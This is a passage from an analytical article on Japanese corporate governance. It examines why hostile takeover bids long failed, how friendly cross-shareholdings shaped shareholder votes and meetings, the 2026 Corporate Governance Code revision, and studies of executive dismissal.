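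Pickens said he had no agreement to sell the shares back. The opinion piece calls this inconsistent with a loan secured on them, though the two are compatible in principle, because a lender can take the security only if the borrower fails to pay. But in April 1991 Pickens announced that he would sell, and he later wrote that the stake was going back to its former owner and that he would make no profit. One would expect this if Watanabe had carried the risk throughout, although it does not prove a prior agreement. The Shashi's *Answering Boone Pickens*, a later company history, claims that he never paid for the shares.

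The doubts about Pickens's financing make the vote a poor measure of loyalty to management. An independent shareholder who disliked Toyota's influence could still have refused to give four board seats to a man who might be acting for a speculator. Watanabe's role as lender became public only after both meetings, but Koito had made its suspicions known well before the second.

### The bid that Pickens never made

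Pickens complained that American companies would have welcomed him onto their boards if he had made them the same promises. Recio finds this unconvincing because Gulf, Unocal and Phillips had not invited him onto theirs. One of Recio's sources close to Koito called the idea "flatly ludicrous". Refusing a board seat to an unwelcome minority shareholder was therefore not peculiar to Japan or the keiretsu.

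In the United States, a raider whom the directors refused could offer to buy all the other shareholders' stock for cash. Pickens never did this at Koito. A company spokesman said in April 1989 that neither Koito nor Toyota would sell to him, but he had made no offer, so they gave up no money by saying so. Even if every other shareholder had sold to him, he would have had to buy at least 11 percent of the company from the friendly block to get from 26.4 percent to a majority.

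Toyota would probably have refused a high price for its Koito shares on commercial grounds, whatever it thought of Koito's managers. Pickens wanted Koito to stop selling headlamps to Toyota at what he believed were low prices, so his victory would have raised Toyota's costs. The banks and other institutions in the block had less to lose from higher headlamp prices. They might still have refused a premium, out of loyalty or to protect their business with Toyota and Koito, but nobody offered them one.

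## Hostile bids and activist campaigns from the 1980s to 2026

Pickens did not offer to buy control of Koito, but other investors did make such offers for Japanese companies. *The Enigma of Hostile Takeovers in Japan* (Puchniak and Nakahigashi, 2018) reports that every hostile bid up to then had failed, although academics and journalists had predicted a wave of takeovers for decades. Hostile bids have since become more common, and at least one has succeeded.

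### Counting the bids

No single count covers the whole period. Older accounts list hostile bids, while recent statistics cover unsolicited tender offers. An unsolicited tender offer is a public offer to buy shares from a company's shareholders at a stated price, made without the board's prior consent. This category is wider than hostile bids because some boards later accept the offer.

| Period | Bids | Successes |
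| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1970s to late 1980s | Several large hostile share purchases a year | None |
| 2000 to 2007 | At least eight prominent hostile bids | None |
| 2012 to 2021 | About 18 unsolicited tender offers | At least one |
| A 17-month period after 2021 | At least seven unsolicited tender offers | No count available |

This section's account of the years before 2008 comes from Puchniak and Nakahigashi. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, independent Japanese investors bought large stakes in several major companies every year. None of them removed the managers, but many made money from greenmail paid by the managers. Industrial companies also occasionally attempted hostile takeovers. In 1985 the bearing maker Minebea failed to take over Sankyo Seiki, a maker of precision machinery. In the United States, by comparison, 27 of the 85 hostile bids made in 1988 succeeded.

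If Japanese bids had the same 32 percent chance of success as those American ones, eight independent bids would all fail about 5 percent of the time. The run of failures from 2000 to 2007 is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is not overwhelming. Most of the bids took place within about two years, so the failure of one may have affected the next.

Unsolicited offers made up 3.8 percent of Japan's 476 tender offers from 2012 to 2021, according to Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) figures reported by the Asia Business Law Journal. The share was 19 percent in Britain, 16.6 percent in the United States, 9.2 percent in Germany and 0.9 percent in France. A low share is therefore not proof of cross-shareholding. In many countries hostile bids are rare because most listed companies have a controlling owner. Japan's low share needs a different explanation, since only about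 a tenth of companies on the Tokyo exchange have had a controlling owner in recent decades.

Japan also had many mergers. Puchniak and Nakahigashi put the number of mergers and acquisitions at about 500 a year in the 1950s and 2,000 a year by 1985. For most of the 1980s, Japan had more of them per 10,000 companies than the United States did. Japanese managers were evidently willing to combine companies as long as they could choose the partner.

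### Bids that nobody made

A bidder who expects to lose usually doesn't bid, so the biggest effect of friendly blocks may be to deter bids altogether. The number of bids and their success rate therefore don't directly measure how well the blocks protected managers.

Suppose a takeover attempt costs 1 billion yen and is worth 4 billion if it succeeds. A sensible bidder goes ahead if the chance of success is above 25 percent. There are 100 badly run companies, and without friendly blocks a bid for any of them would have a 40 percent chance. Bidders try all 100 and win 40. If 80 of the companies have blocks that cut the chance to 5 percent, bidders try only the other 20 and win eight. The success rate is 40 percent in both cases, even though the blocks have prevented 32 takeovers.

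If bidders had judged their chances this well in Japan, some of their bids should have succeeded, but they may have been too optimistic. Puchniak and Nakahigashi describe experienced investors who risked billions of dollars because they believed dispersed ownership and low share prices made Japanese companies easy to take over. Other bidders may have expected to profit even if they lost, as the greenmailers of the 1980s did. A high failure rate could therefore reflect a strong block, poor forecasts or bidders who did not much care about winning.

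Many potential bidders also stayed away for reasons unrelated to the target's shareholders. In a 2006 survey cited by Puchniak and Nakahigashi, 77 percent of Japanese executives said they would not consider a hostile takeover. This reluctance could have kept bids rare even at companies with no block of friendly shareholders.

In the late 1990s, banks had to sell shares to meet capital requirements. This episode is more informative because the blocks shrank for reasons unrelated to takeovers. Puchniak and Nakahigashi's measure of stable shareholding fell from 53.5 percent of the market in 1997 to 32.9 percent in 2006, and the mid-2000s brought an unprecedented number of hostile bids, as one would expect if the blocks had been deterring bidders. But the new bidders still lost, so shareholders' behaviour in individual cases matters too.

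### Five bids compared

| Bid | Managers' defence | What important shareholders did | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M&A Consulting for Shoei, 2000 | Appeal to friendly shareholders | Refused to sell | Failed |
| Livedoor for Nippon Broadcasting, 2005 | Warrants for a friendly shareholder, blocked in court | Bought more shares and borrowed a key asset | Failed |
| Oji Paper for Hokuetsu Paper, 2006 | New shares for a friendly company | Did not challenge the defence in court | Failed |
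| Steel Partners for Bull-Dog Sauce, 2007 | Warrants that excluded the bidder | Approved the warrants | Failed |
| SBI for Shinsei Bank, 2021 | Opposition, later withdrawn | The government did not support the managers' resistance | Succeeded |

The bid for Shoei most clearly shows the effect of friendly shareholders. Yoshiaki Murakami, a former government official who ran M&A Consulting, offered 40 percent more than the company's 1999 share price. He ended up with only 6.5 percent of the shares because stable and friendly holders would not sell. Either their business with Shoei was worth more to them than the premium, or their own managers valued loyalty for other reasons.

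In February 2005 Livedoor, an internet company run by the 32-year-old Takafumi Horie, used after-hours trading to raise its stake in Nippon Broadcasting System to 38 percent. The broadcaster responded by offering warrants, which are rights to buy new shares, to a friendly shareholder. If the shareholder had used them all, the number of shares would have risen by 140 percent and Livedoor's stake would have fallen to about 16 percent.

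The Tokyo courts stopped the issue. Japanese judges asked whether a share issue was mainly meant to raise money or to keep the managers in control, and the broadcaster did not deny that it wanted to dilute Livedoor's stake. The Tokyo High Court ruled that directors elected by shareholders may not choose who those shareholders are. It left exceptions for abusive bidders, such as greenmailers and bidders planning to strip the company's assets.

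Livedoor won in court but failed to take over the broadcaster. The broadcaster's largest friendly shareholder bought more of its shares, and another friendly company borrowed many of the broadcaster's Fuji TV shares, which were the main reason Horie wanted the company. Ninety percent of the employees signed a statement backing the managers. In April Livedoor sold its stake to the largest friendly shareholder for a small profit. The case is good evidence that friendly shareholders could protect managers without the law's help. It is weaker evidence that they could do so just by holding their existing shares, because the broadcaster's allies had to spend money and remove the asset Horie wanted.

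Oji Paper's bid for Hokuetsu was unusual because the bidder was an established manufacturer, not a fund or a young internet company. Hokuetsu defended itself partly by issuing new shares to Mitsubishi Corporation, the Mitsubishi group's trading company. Puchniak and Nakahigashi think that its defensive measures clearly broke the existing takeover law, yet nobody sued. Foreign investors owned 25 percent of Hokuetsu and had no obvious reason to protect its managers, but they didn't sue either. A legally doubtful defence can therefore work if none of the shareholders it harms sues.

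SBI, a Japanese financial group, succeeded in its hostile bid for Shinsei Bank largely because the government was an influential shareholder. According to IFLR's *M&A Guide 2025* (2025), the managers dropped their opposition because they could not go against the government's view. The case shows that an important shareholder can make managers give way, but most companies have no shareholder with that kind of influence, so it is not evidence that hostile bidders can now expect to win at an ordinary company.

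### Bull-Dog's shareholders and the Supreme Court

Steel Partners, an American fund, owned about 10 percent of Bull-Dog Sauce when it offered to buy the rest in May 2007. Bull-Dog proposed to give every shareholder three warrants for each share. The other shareholders could exchange each warrant for a new share, while Steel would receive cash for its warrants. If all the others used their warrants, Steel's stake would shrink from 10.25 percent to about 2.8 percent.

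The company put the plan to its annual meeting, where shareholders approved it with 88.7 percent of the votes present, or 83.4 percent of all votes. These figures imply a turnout of about 94 percent, with about 10.6 percent of all votes opposed. Steel's own stake accounts for nearly all of that opposition.

So much support cannot have come only from companies with business ties to Bull-Dog. If such companies held a third of the votes and all supported the plan, the managers must also have won almost nine tenths of the remaining votes, excluding Steel's. Even if such companies held half, the managers must have won more than four fifths of the rest. Many shareholders with no business with Bull-Dog to protect evidently preferred its managers to Steel.

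Puchniak and Nakahigashi ask why a defence was necessary if almost nobody wanted to sell. One possible answer is that shareholders who think an offer is too low may still accept it, because they fear being left with a small stake in a company that the bidder controls. A vote lets them reject the bidder together. But the defence cost the other shareholders money, because their company paid Steel $18.7 million. The payment resembled greenmail, except that shareholders had voted for it and Steel had not agreed to leave.

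Steel asked the courts to block the warrants, arguing that they treated shareholders unequally. The Supreme Court refused in August 2007. It reasoned that shareholders should judge whether a bidder would harm the company's interests, because those interests ultimately belong to them. Courts should accept that judgment, it held, unless the process was seriously flawed, for example because shareholders had received misleading information. The court also found the unequal treatment fair because Steel received compensation.

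This reasoning gives friendly shareholders a second way to protect managers. Besides refusing to sell their own shares, they can vote to dilute a bidder who has bought other people's. Suppose a bidder owns 20 percent of a company, friendly companies own 30 percent, and investors with no ties to either side own the remaining 50 percent. If the holders of 60 percent of those independent shares vote, the managers need just over a third of their votes to win a simple majority, or hardly any if the bidder may not vote.

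*Designing a New Framework to Regulate Hostile Takeovers in a Changing Japan* (Aronson and Matsunaka, 2025) examines five court decisions from after 2020. In the Fuji Kosan case, the court held that a simple majority was enough to approve a takeover defence. In the Tokyo Kikai case, a raider had bought about 40 percent of the company on the market, and the court accepted a vote that excluded the raider. The courts have not settled how to treat the votes of shareholders who do business with the target. If these votes count as ordinary shareholder approval, managers can use cross-holdings to obtain permission for a defence that they could not adopt alone.

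Courts have set limits on takeover defences. At Nihon Asia Group, the court stopped a defence because the board had acted without a shareholder vote. At Mitsuboshi, 54.46 percent of the shareholders' votes at the meeting favoured a defence, but the court blocked it as disproportionate because its terms did not make clear how the bidders could back down and avoid dilution.

### Stable shareholders, employee boards and the law

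Puchniak and Nakahigashi attribute the failure of hostile bids to three causes. Stable shareholders, though numerous and individually small, valued their business with the company more than a bidder's premium. Career employees ran both the target companies and the banks, insurers and manufacturers that owned the shares. The case law was uncertain and usually favoured managers. Puchniak and Nakahigashi consider the law less important than the shareholders and the corporate culture.

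Their ranking fits Livedoor's bid, in which the managers prevailed despite losing in court. It also fits Japan's rules on tender offers, some of which help bidders. In Britain, anyone who acquires more than 30 percent of a listed company must offer to buy all the other shares. Under the Japanese rules that Puchniak and Nakahigashi describe, a bidder could seek a bare majority without offering to buy the remaining shares, so gaining control required less money than in Britain.

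Before 2005, courts often accepted a board's claim that it was issuing shares to a friendly company because it needed capital, which let managers create a friendly block of shares after a bidder had appeared. But in 1989 the Tokyo District Court stopped the supermarket chains Chujitsuya and Inageya from issuing shares to each other to dilute the stake of a raider who had invested in both.

The cultural explanation is harder to test. Puchniak and Nakahigashi argue that career employees saw their company as a community and disliked the idea of selling it. They infer this partly from the fact that shareholders without business ties refused to support raiders, but the culture is supposed to explain that refusal. Those shareholders may have distrusted particular bidders or expected a better price later. The large number of friendly mergers also suggests that managers objected less to selling companies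 than to losing control over who bought them.

The size of friendly shareholders' stakes can explain some of the failures without reference to culture. Puchniak and Nakahigashi put stable shareholding at 66.1 percent in 1985 and say it stayed above half until 1999. If all stable shareholders were loyal, no bidder could have gained control of a typical company. The measure probably overstates stable shareholding, but even at NLI's lower estimate for 1991, a bidder had almost no chance.

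By the mid-2000s, cross-holdings at an average company could make a takeover much harder but no longer ruled it out. If stable shareholders owned 32.9 percent of a company and refused to sell, a bidder needed about 75 percent of the remaining shares for a majority. Using NLI's figure of 24.3 percent for 2004, it needed about 66 percent. A generous offer might have reached either level.

However, banks mostly sold shares in large, highly valued companies and kept those in companies that depended on them for loans, according to work by the legal scholar Gen Goto that Puchniak and Nakahigashi cite. Foreign investors also preferred large companies. The small and medium-sized companies that raiders wanted, which were easier to afford, therefore kept more of their friendly shareholders than the market average suggests. Cross-holdings thus explain the raiders' failures in the 2000s better than the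 national figures imply.

Managers did not seem to think that their remaining friendly shareholders were enough to protect them. The number of listed companies with formal plans for resisting a bid reached 571 in 2008, according to figures that Aronson and Matsunaka cite, and such plans would have added little if holders of a safe majority of shares had already promised not to sell. A company with a plan typically announced that it might issue warrants if a bidder crossed a certain threshold, often 20 percent, or ignored the company's procedures.

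Cross-holdings alone probably made a bid for a typical company pointless in the 1980s, but after 2000 managers often also needed support from unconnected shareholders, new share issues or the courts. The effects of these defences cannot be separated precisely because the defences depended on one another. If cross-shareholders held 30 percent of a company, for example, its managers might need their votes to win approval for warrants, and need the warrants to stop a bidder from buying everyone else's shares.

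### Bids since 2019

In December 2019 The Japan Times (2019) reported record shareholder activism and rare hostile bids by Japanese companies. The technology company Hoya, for instance, had offered to buy NuFlare Technology to stop Toshiba from taking full control of it. Bids by companies matter because so many executives in 2006 had ruled out hostile takeovers. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) also dates the increase in hostile offers to 2019, and suggests that pressure on companies to increase shareholder value and a change in public attitudes were partly responsible.

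In 2023 METI published guidelines on how boards should respond to takeover proposals. Under the guidelines, managers should report a proposal to the board promptly, and the board should give "sincere consideration" to any bona fide offer (Iitani, Monroe-Sheridan and colleagues, 2025, in *GPG Corporate M&A 2025 Vol 1*). The increase was already under way in 2019, so the guidelines cannot have started it, though they may have accelerated it. They apply to directors and do not require friendly shareholders to sell.

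The board of Chilled & Frozen Logistics changed its position after an unsolicited offer from the logistics company AZ-COM Maruwa. The company at first asked for more time to consider the offer, mentioning vague interest from others. Aronson and Matsunaka report that pressure on the company grew until another buyer acquired it on terms that were good for shareholders. The managers' attempt to delay had failed, but the case would not be included in a count of successful hostile bids because the original bidder lost.

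Other bids failed. In August 2024 the Canadian convenience-store company Alimentation Couche-Tard publicly proposed to buy Seven & i Holdings, the owner of 7-Eleven. Law.asia reports that the founding family made a rival proposal but could not finance it. Couche-Tard withdrew its proposal in July 2025. Aronson and Matsunaka wrote that month that they could find no successful hostile takeover by a truly foreign bidder.

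In 2025, the motor manufacturer Nidec made an unsolicited offer for all the shares of Makino Milling Machine. According to Chambers' *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025), Nidec would go ahead if it obtained half of the votes. Makino asked for a higher minimum and more time to look for other buyers. A higher minimum allows a smaller block of loyal shareholders to defeat an offer alone. The block must hold half of the votes if the offer requires half, but just over a third if it requires two thirds. Nidec withdrew its offer in May 2025.

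The contest for the software company Fuji Soft shows how a third of the votes can block a takeover. According to the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, the investment firm KKR obtained 34.1 percent of the shares in November 2024 at 8,800 yen each. Its rival Bain proposed to pay 7 percent more and had the support of the founding family, which owned 18.57 percent. But KKR now had enough votes to block a merger, and Bain withdrew the following February. A group of loyal companies with the same stake could also stop a buyer who needed full ownership.

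More takeover bids now fail, partly because more are made. ION Analytics counts four failed takeover approaches in 2025, whereas every public deal was completed in seven of the eight years before 2018. ION attributes the earlier record to friendly deals within groups, supported by cross-shareholdings, and notes that boards could force through deals that were bad for minority shareholders. Friendly shareholders could thus help managers sell a company cheaply to an ally, as well as block a sale to an outsider.

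The four failures were a small part of a busy market. Chambers' *Japan* reports 135 tender offers in 2025, up from 100 in 2024, excluding companies' offers for their own shares. Activists, who usually seek changes at a company without buying control, also ran more public campaigns, with 85 in 2025 compared with 45 in 2024, according to JPMorgan figures cited by Suzuki, Kumagai and Goto in *Latest rule-making and trends in take-private transactions involving listed companies in Japan*.

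This increase in bids is consistent with the idea that large blocks had been deterring outsiders. But while the blocks were shrinking, companies also came under pressure from the government, the stock exchange and institutional investors, and many gave up their formal takeover defences. The increase therefore cannot show how much of the change came from smaller blocks.

### Toyota and Nintendo

In March 2026, the American fund Elliott Investment Management forced Toyota to raise its bid for Toyota Industries, the machinery maker from which the Toyota group grew. This was a more important victory than any Pickens had won at Koito. CNA reports that critics had questioned the bid's transparency and its fairness to minority shareholders.

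But Elliott won a higher price and did not gain control of the company. Toyota was a friendly buyer that needed other shareholders to sell, whereas at Koito, Toyota and its allies already had what they wanted and needed only to vote against change. An activist has more leverage over a group that wants to buy shares than over one that wants to keep a board in office. The raised bid therefore shows that outsiders could make a keiretsu deal more expensive, but not that they could remove a member company's managers.

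CNA also describes Toyota's plan, still pending in March 2026, to arrange for banks and insurers to sell about $19 billion of its shares. Banks and insurers held many of the market's one-way stakes, so a sale on this scale could remove more friendly votes than ending a few reciprocal holdings with suppliers. The effect on control depends on the buyers. If investors with no ties to Toyota buy the shares, outsiders gain votes. If Toyota buys them back, the remaining friendly shareholders' percentage of the company rises slightly.

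In late February 2026, Nintendo announced that banks, including Kyoto Financial, would sell $1.9 billion of its shares and that it would buy back some of its own stock. Kyoto Financial had owned Nintendo shares since the 1960s. A manager at the bank said Nintendo had proposed the sale. The bank already planned to reduce its cross-shareholdings by more than 100 billion yen by March 2029, and it had sped up somewhat because of requests from the market.

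Managers may have asked a loyal shareholder to sell because a friendly block had become a liability, since regulators disapproved of it and activists looked for companies that were slow to reform. Yasuhiro Kikuchi of Mizuho Securities told reporters that it was becoming harder to use stable shareholders as a shield and fight "to the bitter end".

Another explanation is that Toyota and Nintendo had little need for the protection, because very few bidders could raise enough money to buy either company, with or without a friendly block. Smaller companies have more to fear when friendly shareholders sell, and Goto's findings suggest that they kept more of their stable shareholders when the banks first sold. Their handling of the remaining stakes will better show whether managers are willing to face outside shareholders without a friendly block.

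## Shareholder meetings: how friendly votes muted criticism

Managers of large Japanese companies usually knew the result of a shareholder meeting before it began. Shareholders could send in their votes or proxies ahead of time, and stable shareholders sent theirs to the managers. At Koito in 1990, the company had 61.1 percent of the proxies the day before the meeting. Hayashi (2013), in *Corporate Ownership and Governance Reforms in Japan*, writes that shareholders almost never voted down a management proposal while cross-shareholding was intact. Group companies voted for one another's proposals, with or without an explicit agreement.

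Friendly votes ensured that a president would win, but it was several other customs that prevented awkward questions from the floor.

### One day in June

Most Japanese companies end their financial year in March. Shareholders registered at year-end can vote only within the next three months, so annual meetings usually take place in June. By the 1990s nearly all of these companies met on the same day, though the law does not require it. This peak day is the second-to-last business day of June, or the Friday before if that day is a Monday. The share of March-year companies meeting on the peak day rose through the 1980s and reached 96.2 percent in 1995, according to 河谷 (2023), *【1分解説】株主総会集中日とは？*.

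The share of companies meeting on the most popular date has since fallen by about two thirds. The Japan Times (2017) gives 32.2 percent for 2016 and 29.6 percent for 2017. The share reached a record low of 25.3 percent in 2025, then rose to 30.6 percent in 2026, when 656 of 2,142 companies chose 26 June, according to Japan Exchange Group (2026). It passed 30 percent for the first time since 2020. The average meeting date has not changed in three years, according to 河谷 (2026) in *2026年株主総会シーズンの特徴と課題*, so the rise is probably not a return to the old custom.

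The clustering of meeting dates hurt small shareholders most. Someone with shares in ten companies could attend only one or two of the meetings. An institution could vote at all ten without attending any, but its staff had to study all the proposals in the same few weeks. The Japan Times (2024) reported that investors were still complaining that the crowded calendar limited their contact with companies. Clustering therefore better explains why few shareholders asked questions than why few voted against the managers.

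Meetings have also become longer, and shareholders are more likely to ask questions. Schaede reports that meetings lasted about twenty minutes while cross-shareholdings were intact. On the peak day in 2026, the engineering company Organo met for 59 minutes with 50 shareholders present, according to its *General Meeting of Shareholders* (2026), and Mitsui E&S's *Report of the 123rd Ordinary General Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) records 90 minutes with 60 shareholders. Two companies are too few to establish an average, but the evidence on questions is better. Hayashi, using annual surveys of shareholder meetings, reports that the share of meetings without a single question from a shareholder fell from more than 80 percent in 1998 to 30 percent in 2011.

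### The sōkaiya

The sōkaiya threatened to reveal a company's embarrassing secrets at its shareholder meeting unless it paid them, and offered, for a fee, to make the meeting go smoothly for the managers. Stockopedia's *Japan's shareholder meetings run on bunk clockwork* explains that companies responded by holding their meetings at the same time, which reduced each one's chance of becoming a target. Clustering was therefore partly a defence against extortion, but it kept ordinary critics away just as well.

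Japanese company law now forbids companies from giving anyone a benefit in connection with the exercise of shareholders' rights, so a manager who pays for silence also breaks the law. A major scandal involving sōkaiya racketeers broke in 1997, and their influence declined over the following years.

Sōkaiya and the friendly block both made meetings quiet. Sōkaiya could intimidate people in the room but could do little about an institution that had already sent in its vote, so a company with no friendly block might have had a silent meeting and still lost the vote. The friendly block could outvote a critic but could not stop him from speaking. A company with a large block and no sōkaiya might therefore have won easily despite a stormy meeting, which is roughly what happened at Koito.

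The decline in silent meetings after 1998 cannot be attributed separately to weaker sōkaiya or smaller friendly shareholdings, because both changes happened at the same time. Hayashi also reports that institutional investors opposed management proposals at about 20 percent of companies until around 2000, and at about 60 percent from 2005. Fear of the sōkaiya probably does not explain their earlier restraint, since institutions could vote without attending. A more plausible explanation is that fewer independent institutions held shares, and those few saw little point in opposing managers who were certain to win.

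### How a block changes the published result

A dissident facing a friendly block of 40 percent needs more than 83.3 percent of the independent votes to win a majority if everyone votes, and almost 92 percent if only 80 percent of the independent shares vote.

The block also makes the managers look more popular than they are, because the percentage of votes in favour that companies publish for each proposal includes the friendly votes. The table shows the percentage of independent votes that went against a proposal, assuming that everyone votes and that the whole block supports the managers.

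| Published approval | No friendly block | 20 percent block | 40 percent block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 percent | 5.0 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| 90 percent | 10.0 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| 80 percent | 20.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| 70 percent | 30.0 | 37.5 | 50.0 |
| 60 percent | 40.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 |

If friendly shareholders cast 40 percent of the votes, all for the president, he wins 70 percent of the total even when half of the independent votes go against him, and 60 percent when two thirds do.

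Friendly votes affect how a rule in Japan's Corporate Governance Code works. When a proposal passes but attracts considerable opposition, the board should analyse the reasons and respond. During consultation on the 2026 version, some people asked for a numerical threshold, such as 20 percent against. The regulators refused because shareholder bases differ, but said that companies could usefully set their own, according to *Japan's Corporate Governance Code* (2026), a guide by the law firm Miyake & Partners. A uniform 20 percent threshold would have been easiest on managers with the largest friendly blocks. With no block, a fifth of independent votes would reach it, whereas with a 40 percent block it would take a third. To learn what independent shareholders thought, a board would have to exclude the friendly votes.

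### Votes that managers lost

If friendly votes protected managers' proposals, the first defeats should have come at companies where outsiders had gained a large share of the votes. Hayashi's examples are consistent with this. In 2005 shareholders voted down management proposals at Tokyo Electron, Yokogawa and Fanuc, where foreigners had 41.5, 22.1 and 44.0 percent of the votes, respectively.

The foreign shareholders at Yokogawa, with 22.1 percent, could not have defeated an ordinary proposal without help. They could have blocked a proposal needing two thirds of the votes, such as a change to the company's articles, if turnout was below about 66 percent, because they would then have held more than a third of the votes cast. At higher turnout, some Japanese shareholders must also have voted against the managers.

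Three defeats are weak evidence about how ownership affects votes. Managers at other companies with many foreign shareholders won their votes that year. A low foreign stake also does not mean that friendly shareholders hold a large block, since individuals or domestic funds may own the remaining shares.

 

In 2008, according to Hayashi, Steel Partners proposed replacing the chief executive of Aderans, a hair-products company, and electing three outside directors. Bull-Dog Sauce had fended off the same American fund a year earlier. Foreigners owned 51.1 percent of Aderans. Many other institutions joined Steel Partners in opposing the reappointment of the incumbent directors, and the managers lost the vote. Shareholders could therefore vote out the managers of a Japanese company once friendly shareholders no longer held most of its shares.

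Outsiders have also become more willing to make proposals of their own. Hayashi counts 17 companies that received shareholder proposals in 1997 and 36 in 2010. Sugimoto and Fukuhara (2025), in *Record Number of Shareholder Proposals Show Increasing Awareness of Corporate Governance*, report 398 proposals at 113 companies in June 2025 alone. That is still only about one in twenty of the companies that met that month, and most of the growth came long after the steepest fall in cross-shareholding. Smaller friendly blocks may have made proposals worth trying, but they cannot by themselves explain why the increase came so late.

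Managers can also win support from shareholders who have no business ties to the company. At Bull-Dog, most such shareholders must have voted for the takeover defence. To measure the effect of strategic stakes, researchers would need to compare how strategic and independent shareholders voted on the same proposal. Comparing companies with large and small strategic blocks would be less reliable, because companies with large blocks also tend to differ in size, dependence on banks and the attention they get from foreign investors.

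### What the Corporate Governance Code requires

The Code, which took effect in 2015, requires listed companies to follow each principle or explain publicly why they do not. It is not a statute, and companies are not fined for ignoring it.

Principle 1-4 deals with strategic shareholdings. In the version of the 2026 text that the Nagoya Stock Exchange proposed to adopt, it has four parts:

- A company should disclose its policy on reducing its strategic shareholdings. Every year its board should examine whether each holding has a proper purpose and whether the benefits and risks justify the cost of capital, and the company should disclose what the board examined.
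- It should publish specific standards for voting the shares, and follow them.
- If a strategic shareholder wants to sell its shares in the company, the company should not obstruct the sale, for example by hinting that it will reduce trade.
- It should not harm its shareholders' common interests by trading with a strategic shareholder without properly checking that the trade makes economic sense.

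The last two rules are not new, though Miyake & Partners describe them as new in emphasis. In February 2026 an official told the panel revising the Code that Supplementary Principles 1.4.1 and 1.4.2, on cross-shareholdings, would become full Principles, according to the minutes in the Financial Services Agency's *The Second Meeting of the Expert Panel* (2026). Companies already had to follow supplementary principles or explain why not, so the promotion made the rules more prominent but no more binding.

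The agency and the Tokyo Stock Exchange completed the revision on 21 July 2026. Their summary, *The Revised Corporate Governance Code to Promote Growth Investments* (2026), focuses on investment, stronger boards and earlier disclosure, and does not mention strategic shareholdings. The revision mostly kept the existing provisions on these shareholdings. Companies have until the end of July 2027 to report how they apply the revised code.

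One related rule, on takeover defences, became weaker in form. The old Code had separate principles on takeover defences and management buyouts, and Iguchi, a panel member, objected to their removal. The Nagoya text's instruction to consider whether a defence serves to keep managers in their posts appears only in the new interpretive guidance, which companies can disregard without giving a reason.

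### Where the rules fall short

The rule on voting standards does not specify what the standards should be. A company could publish a standard of supporting managers unless they have broken the law or lost money for several years, follow it, and still vote for almost every president. Kobu, a panel member who spoke as an investor, suggested adding the words "disclose voting results", but none of the four parts of Principle 1-4 contains this requirement. Shareholders can therefore read a company's voting standards without being able to check how it voted.

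The ban on obstructing sales is also hard to enforce. A shareholder that wants to sell its shares without losing the company's orders has little reason to complain publicly about a call urging it not to sell. It may also fear losing business even if nobody makes a threat. Miyake & Partners warn that a company risks a serious governance failure if it reports compliance while its staff pressure shareholders, though someone would first have to discover the pressure.

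The rule against uneconomic trade could have a larger effect, because it reduces the reward for loyalty. In the earlier example, a company that refused a takeover premium of 2 billion yen kept trade that earned it an extra 3.75 billion yen. If its partner's board reviewed the trade and halved those extra earnings to 1.875 billion yen, selling would be slightly more profitable than staying loyal.

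Shareholders have also had trouble seeing the relevant information in time. Companies list their strategic shareholdings in their annual securities reports, which they traditionally filed shortly after the shareholder meeting. In March 2025 the minister for financial services asked them to file beforehand. In 2026, 88.3 percent of companies with fiscal years ending in March did so, up from 57.7 percent a year earlier, according to the Financial Services Agency's *2026年３月期に係る総会前開示の状況* (2026). But 1,726 of the 1,928 companies that filed early did so less than a week before the meeting, too late for investors who voted a week ahead. Only seven gave shareholders the three weeks that the Code's guidance recommends.

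### Relabelled holdings and proxy advisers

Principle 1-4 covers only shares that a company classifies as strategic. Critics complain that companies can reclassify such shares as pure investments and keep them. The shares then drop out of the strategic total, and the board no longer has to justify them under the Code, although the shareholder may have the same business ties and the same reasons for supporting the managers.

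Suppose strategic shareholders own 40 percent of a company, and the holders of half that block relabel their shares. The official block falls to 20 percent, so a dissident appears to need 62.5 percent of the independent votes. If the relabelled shares still vote with the managers, the dissident needs 83.3 percent of the votes that are actually independent, as before. Relabelling is convincing only if the holders also begin to sell when the price is right or to vote against managers who perform badly.

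Proxy advisers, which recommend votes to institutional investors, have added to the pressure by adopting policies of recommending votes against directors at companies with large strategic holdings. These policies encourage companies to sell the holdings, but also to relabel them. They target the company that owns the shares, while the managers whom the shares protect are at other companies. The advice also sways only independent votes, so a director with a friendly block of 40 percent still wins with 55 percent if three quarters of the independent votes go against him.

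### Persuasion before the meeting

Voting records show how much opposition a proposal faced at the meeting, but not whether managers had already changed it or dropped other proposals to avoid defeat. Hayashi reports that managers sometimes withdrew proposals before the meeting, and that some shareholders withdrew theirs after managers made a proposal of their own.

Suppose ten companies each expect 35 percent of votes to go against one of their directors. Eight replace the director with a candidate who wins 95 percent of the vote, and two keep the director, who wins 65 percent. Average approval is 89 percent. Only two of the recorded votes show substantial opposition, although shareholders also influenced the choice of director at the other eight companies.

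Average approval of management proposals at 500 large companies rose in 2026 even though institutional investors had made their voting criteria stricter, according to 吉川, 山本 and colleagues (2026) in *2026年6月株主総会シーズンの総括（前編）*. They note that companies had also done more to respond. High approval today could therefore mean that managers listened to outsiders before the vote, whereas in the 1980s it could mean that they had no need to listen.

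Friendly shareholders could also use private influence. A bank might tell a president that his expansion plan was reckless, get it changed, and then vote for him as usual, so the record would show only its support. Unanimous votes are therefore good evidence that friendly shareholders did not criticise managers in public, but they do not rule out private criticism by a bank or a large customer.

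## Who could still remove a manager: studies of executive dismissals

Presidents of large Japanese companies were more likely to lose their posts after a bad year than after a good one, so friendly shareholders did not fully protect them. Studies disagree about who removed the presidents and whose interests the dismissals served.

### How the test works

Researchers record, for each company and year, whether the president left and how the company had performed. They then use a regression to estimate how much more likely a president was to leave when results were worse, comparing companies of similar size whose presidents had served for similar periods. Economists call this the sensitivity of turnover to performance. If it were zero, bad results would not have raised a president's risk of being removed by anyone, including lenders and colleagues.

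Most departures were routine. A president typically served four to eight years, then handed over to a colleague and became chairman. Researchers analyse forced departures separately because these routine retirements can obscure the effect of poor results. Suppose 10 percent of presidents retire this way every year whatever the results, and companies force out another 3 percent in normal years and 9 percent in bad ones. The risk of being forced out triples in bad years, but total departures rise by less than half, from 13 to 19 percent.

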